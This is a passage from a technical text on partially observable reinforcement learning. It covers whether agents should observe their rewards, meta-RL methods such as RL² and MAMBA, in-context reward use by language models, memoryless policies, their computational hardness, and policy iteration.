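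There are practical and formal reasons to leave the reward out of an agent's observations. In practice, the reward is often available during training but not when the agent is deployed. For example, a simulator that knows the exact position of every object can reward a robot for placing a box within a centimetre of its target, but a real warehouse may have no instrument that measures this. Formally, an agent that observes its reward can use it to infer the hidden state, which a POMDP does not generally allow. A method that scores 9.5 on the two-armed task with observed reward has therefore solved a different and easier problem than the same task without observed reward.

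Baisero and Amato instead extend their models to predict reward without showing it to the agent. This extension is necessary because of a theorem covered in a later section. An agent with a model of its environment can use its belief to estimate a reward it never observes. For example, a parent can estimate the penalty for a baby's hunger from the pattern of its cries.

Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from the same fact and draw the opposite conclusion. If the reward helps to identify the hidden state, they argue, the agent should use it. The usual belief update takes in only the action and the observation. If r is the reward for the last step, Bayes' rule adds one factor:

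b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) Pr(r | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means that the agent must rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If each combination of state and action always gives the same reward, the new factor is 1 for states in which the action taken would give the observed reward and 0 for all others, so observing a single reward can rule out many states.

In the nursery example, a parent with a belief of 0.5 waited one step, heard a cry and raised the belief in hunger to about 0.91. Now suppose the parent also observes the reward for that step. A reward of −10 means that the baby was hungry before the step, and since waiting doesn't end hunger, the belief becomes 1. A reward of 0 means that the baby was not hungry before the step. It had a 0.1 probability of becoming hungry during the step, so the belief after the cry is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.47.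 Without the reward, the parent's belief is a weighted average of these two. Observing the reward doesn't always make the parent certain, because the reward depends on the baby's state before the step, not after it.

Izadi and Precup tested their update with exact and approximate planning methods on several standard problems and reported gains in speed and solution quality. Baisero and Amato accept that rewards are informative, and for that reason they think an agent that observes them has an advantage it would not have in the original problem.

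The disagreement disappears when the observation already determines the reward. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) assumes that the reward is a known function r(o) of the observation, and includes only actions and observations in the history. An agent that knows this function can calculate its reward from what it observes, so showing it the reward would add no information.

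Researchers in *meta-reinforcement learning*, who train agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, routinely include the reward in the agent's observations. Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, add the reward and the current time step to each observation and call both "readily available in any environment". As a general claim, this contradicts Baisero and Amato's point about deployed agents. It holds for the simulated tasks on which researchers train and test such agents. It also holds for a deployed agent that can measure its own reward, such as a program that chooses headlines and counts the clicks, but not for the warehouse robot.

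Whether researchers give a recurrent policy past rewards as input varies with the type of problem. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) lists the inputs used in earlier implementations. All six for meta-reinforcement learning included past rewards, and none of the six for general POMDPs did. Ni and colleagues found that extra inputs such as past rewards could raise the return by up to 30%, but their best settings included reward only on the meta-reinforcement learning benchmarks.

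Their classification of problems suggests why. In a general POMDP, the hidden part of the state usually affects how the environment changes, so later observations contain information about it. In meta-reinforcement learning, the hidden part is usually the reward function. The observations may contain no information about it, in which case the agent can learn about it only from the reward.

For a designer, the choice comes down to whether the reward will be there when the agent acts. If it will be, withholding it throws away information. If it won't be, a policy trained with it may come to depend on an input that is about to vanish, and its test scores will overstate how well it will do. (The learning algorithm itself may also miss some rewards during training, which raises different problems that a later section covers.)

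### Finding a hidden goal from its reward

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", is the best-known early design for adapting to new tasks with a recurrent network. Training is divided into *trials*. In each trial, the agent plays several episodes of one randomly drawn task, such as a maze with a randomly placed target. At every step, the policy receives the new state or observation, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended. The network keeps its hidden state between episodes within a trial and resets it when a new trial begins.

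The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the total discounted reward over the whole trial, not over a single episode. A policy that spends the first episode searching can therefore score well if the search makes the later episodes shorter, and it learns to search without anyone programming it to. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the weight changes as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation to the current task. After training, the agent still adapts to new tasks even if the weights stay fixed.

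Recognising a terminal goal is useful to an RL² agent because, unlike the single-episode agents of the previous section, it faces the same maze again. It needs to store where the target was, and its input includes the reward and termination flag that mark the agent's arrival there.

The task is a POMDP because the agent can't observe where the goal is. In a single square room, for example, the goal is in one of the four corners, chosen at random for each trial. The agent observes its exact coordinates, but the state also includes the goal's corner, so four different states produce the same observation at every position. The goal stays in the same corner throughout a trial, but the agent doesn't know which corner at the start.

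The agent starts with a belief of 1/4 that the goal is in any given corner. When it enters a corner and gets no goal reward, its belief in that corner falls to 0 and its belief in each of the others rises to 1/3. After a second empty corner, its belief in each of the remaining two is 1/2. On average, the agent visits 2.5 corners to find the goal. It can then go straight there in every later episode of the trial.

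If the agent doesn't observe its reward, it can't learn which corner has the goal, even with a perfect memory of its positions and actions. The walls and the effects of each move are the same wherever the goal is, so the same actions produce the same coordinates in all four cases. The belief stays at 1/4 for each corner, even after the agent has stood on the goal. The same thing happens in the second row of the two-armed table.

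Rimon and colleagues confirmed this in Rooms-3, a larger version of the task. It has three rooms in a row, joined by short corridors. Each room is three by three cells and has a goal in one corner. The agent observes its coordinates and has to visit the goals from left to right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −0.1 on other steps. The first two goals give their reward only once per episode, but the last keeps giving it while the agent stays there. The goals remain in place for the next episode.

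MAMBA, which Rimon and colleagues built for such tasks, learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains its policy on futures that the model predicts. On Rooms-3, it earned an average return of 156.2 when its observation included the reward and 11.5 when it did not. The agent that did not observe the reward was still trained on it and still had its recurrent memory, so the observed reward accounts for the difference. Rimon and colleagues expected this result, since an agent that does not observe the reward cannot tell one arrangement of goals from another.

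The second agent still earned some reward, because an agent can collect reward without knowing when it does so. It can visit all four corners of each room in turn, which guarantees that it reaches the goals, and then stay in one corner of the last room. That corner is the right one with probability 1/4, so staying there earns an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175 per step, compared with 1 per step for an agent that knows the right corner.

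MAMBA's performance fell much less when it lost part of the history than when it lost the reward. MAMBA trains its recurrent model on the full run of episodes in a task. A version trained only on 64-step stretches, which often left out what had happened earlier in the run, still earned 142.6 on Rooms-3.

Two other tasks in the same paper show when an agent needs to observe reward. In Point Robot Navigation, a robot searches a half-circle for an unmarked point that gives reward. The point affects only the reward, so the robot cannot tell that it has found the point without observing the reward. In Escape Room, the robot searches the wall of a circular room for a hidden door, and the reward is 1 outside the room and 0 inside. The door changes where the robot can move, and the robot's position shows whether it has got out, so it could learn where the door is without observing any reward.

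A reward can also give more information than yes or no. In a third task, a simulated humanoid's reward depends on how fast it moves in a hidden target direction, so it doesn't have to try every direction in turn. In principle, one reward narrows the target to two directions, one on either side of the humanoid's heading, and a second reward at a different heading identifies the right one.

RL² also coped with rewards that are less reliable than those of the two arms above. Duan and colleagues gave each arm a random probability of producing a reward, so even a good arm sometimes produced none. One pull was not enough to judge an arm, so a good policy had to keep some running record of each arm's results. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 83.5, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method from probability theory for such problems.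 With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

To find the cause of this gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index did. The network could therefore hold the necessary record in its hidden state. The gap arose because the slow learning algorithm had failed to find weights that performed as well.

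### Scores in a language model's context

A language model can also receive reward both as a training signal and as an observation. Its *context*, the text it takes as input, can include earlier attempts at a task and their scores. The weights stay fixed as the context grows, so any improvement from one attempt to the next must come from the context. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. Unlike an RL² agent, an ordinary language model may not have been trained on tasks where using such scores increased its reward.

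*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use rewards that appear in their context. After each attempt, a program added the model's answer to the context, followed by the word "Reward" and a number. Before the next attempt, the program told the model either to try something new or to build on its best answers so far.

In one test, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They counted a problem as solved if any of 50 attempts was correct. The model solved 90% of the problems when its context included its past answers and their scores, and 49% when it made each attempt independently. With two methods in which it wrote comments on its own mistakes, it solved 47% and 44%.

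In this test, GPT-4.1 itself rated each step of a solution from 0 to 3 for its chances of reaching 24, so the scores added no outside information. The model could in principle have recalculated them from the answers alone, just as an agent can sometimes calculate its reward from its observation. Writing the scores down saved it that work and kept the results in view.

Other tests used scores that did carry outside information. In one, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and received a numerical reward for each draft. The drafts' overlap with the true abstracts kept rising over 200 rounds, while independent attempts and written self-criticism soon stopped helping. Since the model couldn't have memorised these abstracts, this is the paper's best evidence that the scores guided its writing.

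Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) examined the role of the score more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using the reversal test described above. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science. They compared contexts with the true scores, reversed scores (so that the best attempts had the lowest), random numbers in place of the scores, and no scores.

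The model did better with past attempts than without them in all four versions, and it improved from round to round by almost the same amount in each. Reversing the scores made it slightly worse on some problems, but it still did much better than without past attempts. In the two-armed example, by contrast, reversing the observed reward cut the total from 9.5 to 0.5, far below the 5 that an agent gets by guessing.

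Different versions of the context might produce different past attempts, so Kwon and colleagues also gave six models identical sets of attempts and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, past attempts did not improve performance. In another 133, past attempts helped, but true scores worked no better than reversed or random ones. Performance was best with the true scores in only 14. These counts may understate small effects, because the 133 include ties and most combinations showed no improvement to attribute to the scores.

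A finer measurement shows that the scores do affect the model, but only a little. Kwon and colleagues measured how likely the model was to repeat a given past attempt, using the logarithm of the attempt's probability per token (a word or part of a word). Showing the model its worst attempt without a score raised this figure by 0.416. Adding scores changed it by at most 0.058, about 14% as much. Low scores made repetition less likely and high scores made it more likely, as a reinforcement learner would need.

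The model's actual output followed the same pattern. It repeated its worst attempt in 0.7% of samples when the context included no past attempts, 3.1% when it included them without scores, and 2.5% when it included them with their true scores. Even with its low score shown, a failed attempt was therefore more likely to recur than if it had been left out of the context. Telling the model to try something different hardly reduced this repetition, but moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised that attempt's repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

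On one set of programming problems, the model's average score was 0.245 when it could see its own past attempts and 0.243 when the researchers had shuffled the lines of those attempts. The score fell to 0.122 when the attempts came from a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates the general form of relevant examples, and they consider the process closer to ordinary learning from examples in the context than to reinforcement learning.

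The two studies agree that keeping past attempts in view can help, but differ on how much of the benefit comes from the scores. The 90% result on the Game of 24 doesn't settle this, because the methods that did worse differed in more than the lack of scores. Independent attempts had no past answers in view, and the other two methods relied on written comments. Song and colleagues reported worse results when rewards were absent, but one of these comparisons also removed the instruction to build on the best answers, and another set every score to 0, which marks every attempt as a failure. They didn't test what happens when the scores are reversed.

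Kwon and colleagues' comparison better isolates the effect of the scores, but it covers a narrower range of models. The open models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, the others were mid-range commercial models, and none was known to have more than 100 billion. Song and colleagues also tested larger open models, which may make better use of scores. The task also matters. A score may add little when a model can already write a reasonable program, but a model that has to reconstruct an unknown abstract has little other information to use.

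Kwon and colleagues leave open whether models trained for the purpose would respond more strongly. Such training applies the idea behind RL² to language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, which trains a model across several episodes of the same task. Between episodes, the model writes a reflection on the feedback it received, and it adapts through its context without changing its weights. LaMer improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site.

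*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps past episodes and written reflections in the context, but its training objective is the reward from the final episode. RL² counts the reward from every episode in a trial, so each failed experiment lowers the agent's total reward. If only the last episode counts, early failures carry no penalty, and a model can try a risky strategy to learn from the result.

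## How well the best policy without memory can do

Some agents can neither observe rewards nor store them, and must choose each action from a single observation. How much they lose depends on which states look alike and which action each one requires. Singh and colleagues examined one of the smallest problems in which the loss is large.

### Two states that look the same

The problem has two states, 1a and 1b, which produce the same observation, and two actions, A and B. Action B moves the agent from 1a to 1b, and action A moves it from 1b to 1a. Otherwise, the agent stays in its current state. It receives a reward of R each time it switches states and −R each time it stays.

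Let R = 1 and γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The expected returns are:

| Policy | Start in 1a | Start in 1b |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the state and always switch | 10 | 10 |
| Always take A | −10 | −8 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with A | 8 | 10 |

With only one observation, a deterministic memoryless policy has to take the same action at every step. An agent that always takes A is in 1a after at most one step, and from then on it loses 1 per step. If it starts in 1b, it earns 1 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a return of −8. Always taking B gives the same returns with the starting states swapped, so −8 is the best return a deterministic memoryless policy can get. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives equal chances of 1 and −1 in either state, so the expected return is 0.

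An agent that alternates between actions can go wrong only on its first step. In the worst case it loses 1 and then earns 9, for a return of 8. Alternation needs a clock, so it doesn't count as memoryless here, but remembering the last action works just as well. Taking A always leads to 1a and taking B always leads to 1b, so with this one bit of memory the agent knows its state from the second step onwards and can always switch actions. If both starting states are equally likely, its average return is 9, the highest average possible without seeing the starting state.

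The same fact shows why an even coin is better than a biased one. Let p be the probability of A. After the first step, the agent earns 1 when its action differs from the one before and loses 1 when it repeats itself, so its average reward per step is

2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(1 − 2p)².

This is 0 at p = 1/2 and negative everywhere else, falling to −1 for the two deterministic policies. (Singh and colleagues give 0 as the best discounted return too. An agent that always starts in 1b can do very slightly better by taking A with probability 19/36, which earns 1/36.)

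Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount, and that the best stochastic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. They prove this by making R large, which scales up every reward in the problem, good and bad. The ratio between what an agent could earn and what it does earn is more informative, and in other problems it can also be arbitrarily large.

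### What randomness is good for

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, analyse a problem that works like a combination lock. The lock has K actions and K + 1 positions, numbered 0 to K, which all look the same to the agent. In position 0 only action 1 moves the agent forward, in position 1 only action 2 does, and so on. Any other action sends it back to position 0. In position K, the agent collects a reward of 1 and returns to position 0.

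An agent that starts in position 0 and can count its steps enters the right sequence every time and earns 1/(K + 1) per step. A deterministic memoryless policy always presses the same button, so it earns nothing if K is 2 or more. A stochastic policy sometimes enters the whole sequence by luck. For K = 2, the best stochastic policy earns 0.146 per step, compared with 0.333 for the agent that counts. For K = 4, the best one earns 0.003, and the agent that counts earns 0.2, which is 67 times as much. No single reward exceeds 1, so large rewards can't account for the gap.

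The best memoryless policy in the lock chooses some actions more often than others. For K = 2, it chooses action 1 with probability 0.414 and action 2 with probability 0.586. A wrong action is worse at position 1 than at position 0 because the agent loses its progress, so the policy favours action 2, the correct action at position 1.

Randomising is not always the best response to aliasing. Montúfar and colleagues also describe a problem with two identical-looking states in which the right action brings a large reward and the wrong one a large penalty. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both states. An agent that observed the state would never take the third action, but a memoryless agent may do best by taking it every time.

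The number of ambiguous observations, meaning those that more than one state can produce, limits how much randomness a memoryless policy needs to be optimal. A deterministic policy uses one action per observation. Montúfar and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most |U|(|A| − 1) additional actions in total, where |U| is the number of ambiguous observations and |A| is the number of actions. With no ambiguous observations the limit is 0, which matches the guarantee that a deterministic policy is enough in an MDP. The lock has one ambiguous observation and K actions, and its best policy uses all K, so no lower general limit is possible.

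The proof is geometric. Let x(s, a) be the fraction of time the agent spends taking action a in state s. The average reward is the sum of R(s, a)x(s, a), which is linear in these fractions. In an MDP, the possible sets of fractions form a solid with flat sides, and a linear function on such a solid has a maximum at a corner. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

Aliasing also requires the agent to use the same action probabilities in states that look alike, which leaves a curved set. In the two-state problem, the four fractions are p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². As p varies, they trace a curve with a deterministic policy at each end and the best policy halfway along. Montúfar and colleagues recover flat sides by holding the action probabilities fixed at the ambiguous observations. The best policy under that restriction lies at a corner, where the agent acts deterministically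 on every unambiguous observation.

A learning algorithm can use this result to search a smaller space. Montúfar and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-cell maze in which the agent senses only its immediate surroundings. A full memoryless policy for the maze has 30 free parameters. But only two observations are ambiguous and there are four actions, so an optimal policy needs at most six extra actions. They used policy gradients to train policy models with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 parameters. The 23-parameter model learned best. The 2-parameter model did very badly because it used the same action probabilities for every observation. More recently, Anderson and Montúfar extended the geometric approach from rewards to values, describing the set of value functions that memoryless policies can produce.

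### Deciding what counts as best

In an MDP, a single policy is best from every state, but a memoryless agent in a POMDP may have to give up value in one state to gain it in another. Suppose a building has a north door and a south door, which look different but lead to halls that look identical. In the north hall, action A gives a reward of 100 and action B gives −100. In the south hall, these rewards are swapped. If the agent takes A with probability p, then with γ = 0.9 the value at the north door is 90(2p − 1) and the value at the south door is the negative of that, so any change to p that raises one lowers the other. Singh and colleagues prove the general point with a similar four-state example.

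We therefore need a single score for each policy before we can call one the best. We can average the policy's value over the starting states, weighting each by its probability. If three quarters of agents enter from the north, always taking A is then best. For tasks without an end, Singh and colleagues recommend the average reward per step, which doesn't depend on the starting state if the agent's long-run behaviour is the same from every start.

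The policy with the highest average reward per step also has the highest average discounted value, if each state's value is weighted by how often the agent is in that state under the policy. Let r be a policy's average reward per step and W its average value, weighted this way. The long-run frequencies are the same one step later, so W = r + γW, which gives W = r/(1 − γ).

Policies for tasks with a goal can be judged by a more modest standard. In 1994, the computer scientist Michael Littman called a policy *satisficing* if it reaches the goal from every starting state, however long it takes. Baisero illustrates this with two mazes from Littman's work, in which the agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it.

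In McCallum's maze, a corridor has three branches running south, and the goal is at the end of the middle one. The stretches of corridor on either side of the middle branch look the same, but the agent has to go east in the western stretch and west in the eastern one. A deterministic memoryless policy can't do both, so it never reaches the goal from one side. Kaelbling (1996) makes the same point with an agent looking for a printer, where every deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average.

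Tossing a coin in the ambiguous cells makes the policy satisficing. Suppose only one ambiguous cell lies between the middle branch and each corner. A wrong turn takes the agent to the corner and straight back, which adds two steps. With a fair coin, the agent makes one wrong turn on average before getting through, so having no memory adds an average of two steps.

Satisficing is a weak requirement for stochastic policies, because an agent that picks every move at random will eventually reach the goal in any finite maze where the goal always remains reachable. It may take a very long time, as it did in the corridor with a return trip. The requirement is much stronger for deterministic policies, and whether one can meet it depends on the maze. Baisero's other example, a grid designed by Richard Sutton, has many aliased cells, yet a deterministic memoryless policy reaches the goal from all of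 them.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

A task with |A| actions and |O| observations has |A|^|O| deterministic memoryless policies. Sutton's grid, with 4 actions and 30 observations, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. An MDP with 4 actions and 30 states has just as many, but an algorithm can improve the action in one state without making other states worse. With aliasing, the same choice applies in every state that shares an observation, and it may help in some of those states and hurt in others.

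Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. One of the best-known NP-hard problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "x or y or not z".

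We can turn any such list into a task for a memoryless agent. Each episode begins with a clause chosen at random, which the agent doesn't see. The environment shows the agent the variables in that clause one at a time, and the agent answers "true" or "false" to each. If an answer makes the clause true, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If none does, the reward is 0.

When the agent sees x, it can't tell which clause x came from, so a deterministic memoryless policy gives x the same answer in every clause. The policy therefore assigns true or false to each variable, and it earns 1 in every episode exactly when that assignment makes all the clauses true. Randomising doesn't help, because if a stochastic policy never fails, neither does any fixed set of answers it might give. A fast general method for finding the best memoryless policy would thus solve satisfiability quickly, and with it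 every other problem in NP.

Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a memoryless policy within a fixed fraction of the best one, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

If there is only one observation, an algorithm can find the best deterministic policy by trying each action in turn. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that finding the best stochastic policy is NP-hard even then. The best probabilities can also be irrational. In the lock with K = 2, the probability of 0.414 is exactly √2 − 1. Vlassis and colleagues show that finding the best stochastic policy is at least as hard as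 comparing sums of square roots, a problem not known to be in NP.

All this is still easier than planning with unlimited memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) compares the two for the task of reaching a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Deciding whether a policy with a small, fixed amount of memory can do this is NP-complete (NP-hard but still in NP), whereas no algorithm can decide it in every case for policies with unlimited memory.

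### Improving a policy one step at a time

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that always finds the best policy, but not one that finds a good policy most of the time. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, by van Zuijlen and Antunes, presents such a method for episodes with a fixed number of steps, T. The policy has a separate rule for each time step, so the agent needs to know the current step as well as its current observation.

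When the agent has a clock and a fixed number of steps, randomising brings no benefit. The agent uses each rule only once per episode, so the expected return from a random choice is a weighted average of the returns from each action. An average can't exceed its largest term, so some single action does at least as well. Van Zuijlen and Antunes can therefore search only deterministic policies without lowering the best return they can find. In the two-state problem, however, the agent uses the same p at every step, so the return contains products such as p(1 − p), which are largest at intermediate values of p.

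*Policy iteration* is a standard method for MDPs. It computes the value of every action under the current policy, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats. The version for memoryless policies goes as follows, for an environment whose probabilities are known:

1. Start with any deterministic policy.
2. Work forwards through the episode to compute μₜ(s), the probability that the agent is in state s at step t.
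3. Work backwards from the end to compute Qₜ(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s at step t and following the current policy afterwards.
4. Choose one step t. For each observation o, use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each state, αₜ(s | o), which is proportional to O(o | s)μₜ(s). Then average over the states to get the value of each action, Q̄ₜ(o, a) = Σₛ αₜ(s | o)Qₜ(s, a).
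5. For each observation, switch to the action with the highest Q̄ₜ. Change the rule for step t only.
6. Move to a neighbouring step, bring μ or Q up to date, and repeat from stage 4. Stop when a complete sweep through the episode changes nothing.

In an MDP, the algorithm could improve all the steps together. Here it has to improve them one at a time, because a change at step t affects which states the agent is likely to be in later, and so changes what each later observation indicates about the state.

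Changing several moves at once can make a policy worse even if each change alone would improve it. Suppose an agent that observes nothing starts in cell 0 and moves twice, each time either staying or stepping right. It earns 1 if it ends in cell 1 and loses 1 if it ends in cell 2. Its current policy is to stay both times, which earns 0. Changing either move alone to a step right would earn 1, but if the algorithm changes both together, the agent ends in cell 2 and loses 1. If the algorithm instead changes the first move and then recomputes μ, the new μ puts the agent in cell 1 before its second move, where it should stay. An agent that observed its cell wouldn't have this problem, because it could have one rule for cell 0 and another for cell 1.

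Changing one step at a time guarantees that the expected return never falls. A change at step t doesn't affect the rewards before t, the probability of each observation at t, or Q̄ₜ, which depends only on what the agent does at other steps. The return therefore changes only by the gain in Q̄ₜ from the new actions, which can't be negative. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the process must end.

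The algorithm may end at a policy that is only *locally optimal*, meaning no change to the rule for a single step would improve it. In the same example, suppose the agent earns 1 for ending in cell 0, nothing for cell 1 and 10 for cell 2. Staying both times earns 1. Changing either move alone lowers the reward to 0, so the algorithm stops there and never finds the policy that earns 10. A different starting policy or order of steps may lead to a different local optimum.

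The order also affects the speed. If the algorithm moves from step t to t + 1, it needs to update only μₜ₊₁, and if it moves back to t − 1, only Qₜ₋₁. Van Zuijlen and Antunes prove that schedules needing the least updating always move to a neighbouring step, and that the shortest of these sweeps forwards through the episode and then backwards. In long episodes, sweeping in only one direction and then jumping back to the start takes almost twice as much updating.

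In a randomly generated POMDP with 20 states, 4 observations, 2 actions and 6 steps, the algorithm found the best policy after 11 changes, as an exhaustive search of all 16,777,216 policies confirmed. In a larger random problem, with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, it took 0.7 seconds, while a policy-gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same return. Nobody can check how far the result is from the optimum in problems of this size. Random problems may also be easier than mazes, where an agent often has to change several moves at once to gain anything.

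The method also works without a known model, and it learns faster if the training data include the true states. If a simulator records those states, the learner can estimate μ and Q separately and improve every step from one batch of episodes. If the data contain only observations, actions and rewards, the learner can estimate only the combination of μ and Q, Q̄ₜ, which goes out of date as soon as the policy changes, so it has to collect a new batch after improving each step. In a test with 10-step episodes and 5,000 episodes per batch, the learner without state data needed about ten batches to get close to the learner with it. Both learners produce a policy that acts on observations alone, so the agent doesn't need to see the states after training.

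*Open Problem* (2016) called for a method that comes within any chosen distance of the best memoryless policy under mild conditions, and the problem remains open. Memoryless policy iteration is fast, but the local optimum it reaches is not guaranteed to be that close to the best memoryless policy.

### Results on test problems

Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, argued that the worst-case results had given researchers too gloomy a view. Many practical problems, they suggested, might have good memoryless policies that ordinary learning algorithms could find. They trained deterministic policies on four problems from earlier papers, using a method that a later section explains:

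| Problem | Measure | Without memory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's grid | Total steps to the goal from 46 starting cells | 416 | 404 with full state |
| Office with 89 states | Runs that reached the goal within 251 steps | 77% | 58.6% with a belief-based method |
| Grid with 11 states | Average reward per step | 0.024 | 0.12 with memory |
| Space shuttle | Average reward per step | 1.02 | 1.81 with memory |

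In Sutton's grid, lacking memory adds only 3% to the agent's steps, even though it has 30 different observations for 46 cells. Most cells that look alike there have the same best move.

The office result reflects the limits of the methods available at the time more than any advantage of having no memory. An optimal policy with memory can never do worse than one without, because it can ignore what it remembers. The belief-based planners had to approximate, and their approximations hurt performance more than the lack of memory did. Even so, one of them had a median of 51 steps to the goal, compared with 73 for the memoryless policy.

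In the other two problems, the agent has to act less efficiently to avoid a penalty. The 11-state grid has a goal worth 1 and, directly below it, a penalty cell worth −1. The agent senses only whether there are walls to its east and west, so the cell beside the penalty looks the same as two others. The best deterministic policy goes north in all three to stay away from the penalty. As a result, the agent sometimes pushes against a wall until a random slip carries it onwards. In the shuttle problem, a spacecraft carries supplies between two stations and loses 3 if it hits one while moving forwards, so the best deterministic policy never moves forwards.

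Randomising recovers part of the loss. In 1998, Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards actions that do better than average for a given observation. On the two-state problem, the algorithm started by choosing A with probability 0.1, a policy that earns −0.64 per step, and moved close to the best probability, 1/2. On the 11-state grid, it learned a policy that earned 0.047 per step, almost twice the 0.024 of the best deterministic policy but well short of the 0.12 that an agent with memory earned.

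Another of their tests was an extended version of scissors-paper-stone with five moves. The opponent kept track of how often the learner had made each move and chose its own moves to exploit any pattern. A learner that always makes the same move loses every round in the long run. The best strategy is to play two of the moves with probability 1/3 each and the other three with probability 1/9 each. After 50,000 rounds, every learned probability was within 0.01 of its ideal value.

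The most practical of the four tests was a queue. Jobs of three types arrive at random, and the agent assigns each to one of three servers. Each server is fastest at a different type and has room for ten jobs. The agent sees only the type of the new job, not how full the servers are. Always choosing the fastest server for each type placed 87% of jobs, and the rest were lost because that server was full. The learned policy placed 95% by spreading the load. It randomly sent about a quarter of the jobs of the most common type to the server that is fastest at the rarest type, which was more likely to have room.

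The broadest comparison comes from Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*. They computed the best memoryless policy for 20-step episodes of standard test problems from a public library, most with fewer than 20 states. They represented the policy by variables equal to 0 or 1 and the agent's movements by linear constraints, so that a general-purpose solver could find the optimum. Letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1 gave an upper limit on what any policy with memory could earn.

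To the researchers' surprise, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with memory on 60% of the problems. The detailed results are a little better, with 20 of 28 problems inside the 20% margin. The true gaps may be smaller still, because the researchers measured them against an upper limit on how well a policy with memory could do, not against an actual policy.

These policies have a clock, however, which can partly substitute for memory. In the two-state problem, a clock alone raises the return from 0 to at least 8. In McCallum's maze, an agent with a clock can go east in the ambiguous cells early in the episode and west later, so it reaches the goal from both sides without choosing at random. The library includes a version of this maze, and the gap there was only 8.2%. A policy that had to use the same rule at every step might do considerably worse, so the 60% figure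 doesn't apply to strictly memoryless agents.

The largest gap, 122%, was on the *tiger problem*. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening that door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and, in the standard version, indicates the safe door 85% of the time. An agent that acts on one sound alone can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 from opening the door that seems safe, so it does better to keep listening forever, at −1 per step. After two matching sounds, the probability of being right rises to 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the door is about 6.7. The gap exceeds 100% because an agent that can combine two sounds can expect a positive total reward, while the best an agent without memory can expect is negative.

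Cohen and Parmentier's results are compatible with the worst-case theory, which proves only that bad problems exist, not how common they are. A library of test problems doesn't establish that either, because researchers designed many of the problems to study hidden states and almost all are tiny. The individual cases are more informative than the percentage. Memoryless agents did well where states that looked alike required the same action, as in most of Sutton's grid, or where a mistake delayed the agent by only a step or two. They did badly where the right action differed and a mistake lost a lot of reward, as with the tiger and the shuttle. An engineer who knows the task can often check in advance which of these conditions hold.

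## What value estimates say when different states look alike

A learning algorithm may never find a good memoryless policy, even when one exists. The policy gradient described earlier weights actions by the full return of the episode, so aliasing does not bias its updates. But many algorithms learn values, and most of those estimate the value of one observation from the estimated value of the next. This works well when observations identify the state, but it can credit a reward to the wrong observation when states look alike.

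### Estimating one value from the next

The simplest such method is *temporal-difference learning*, or TD(0). The learner keeps a number V(o) for each observation. After the agent moves from o to o′ and earns reward r, the learner makes the change

V(o) ← V(o) + α [ r + γV(o′) − V(o) ].

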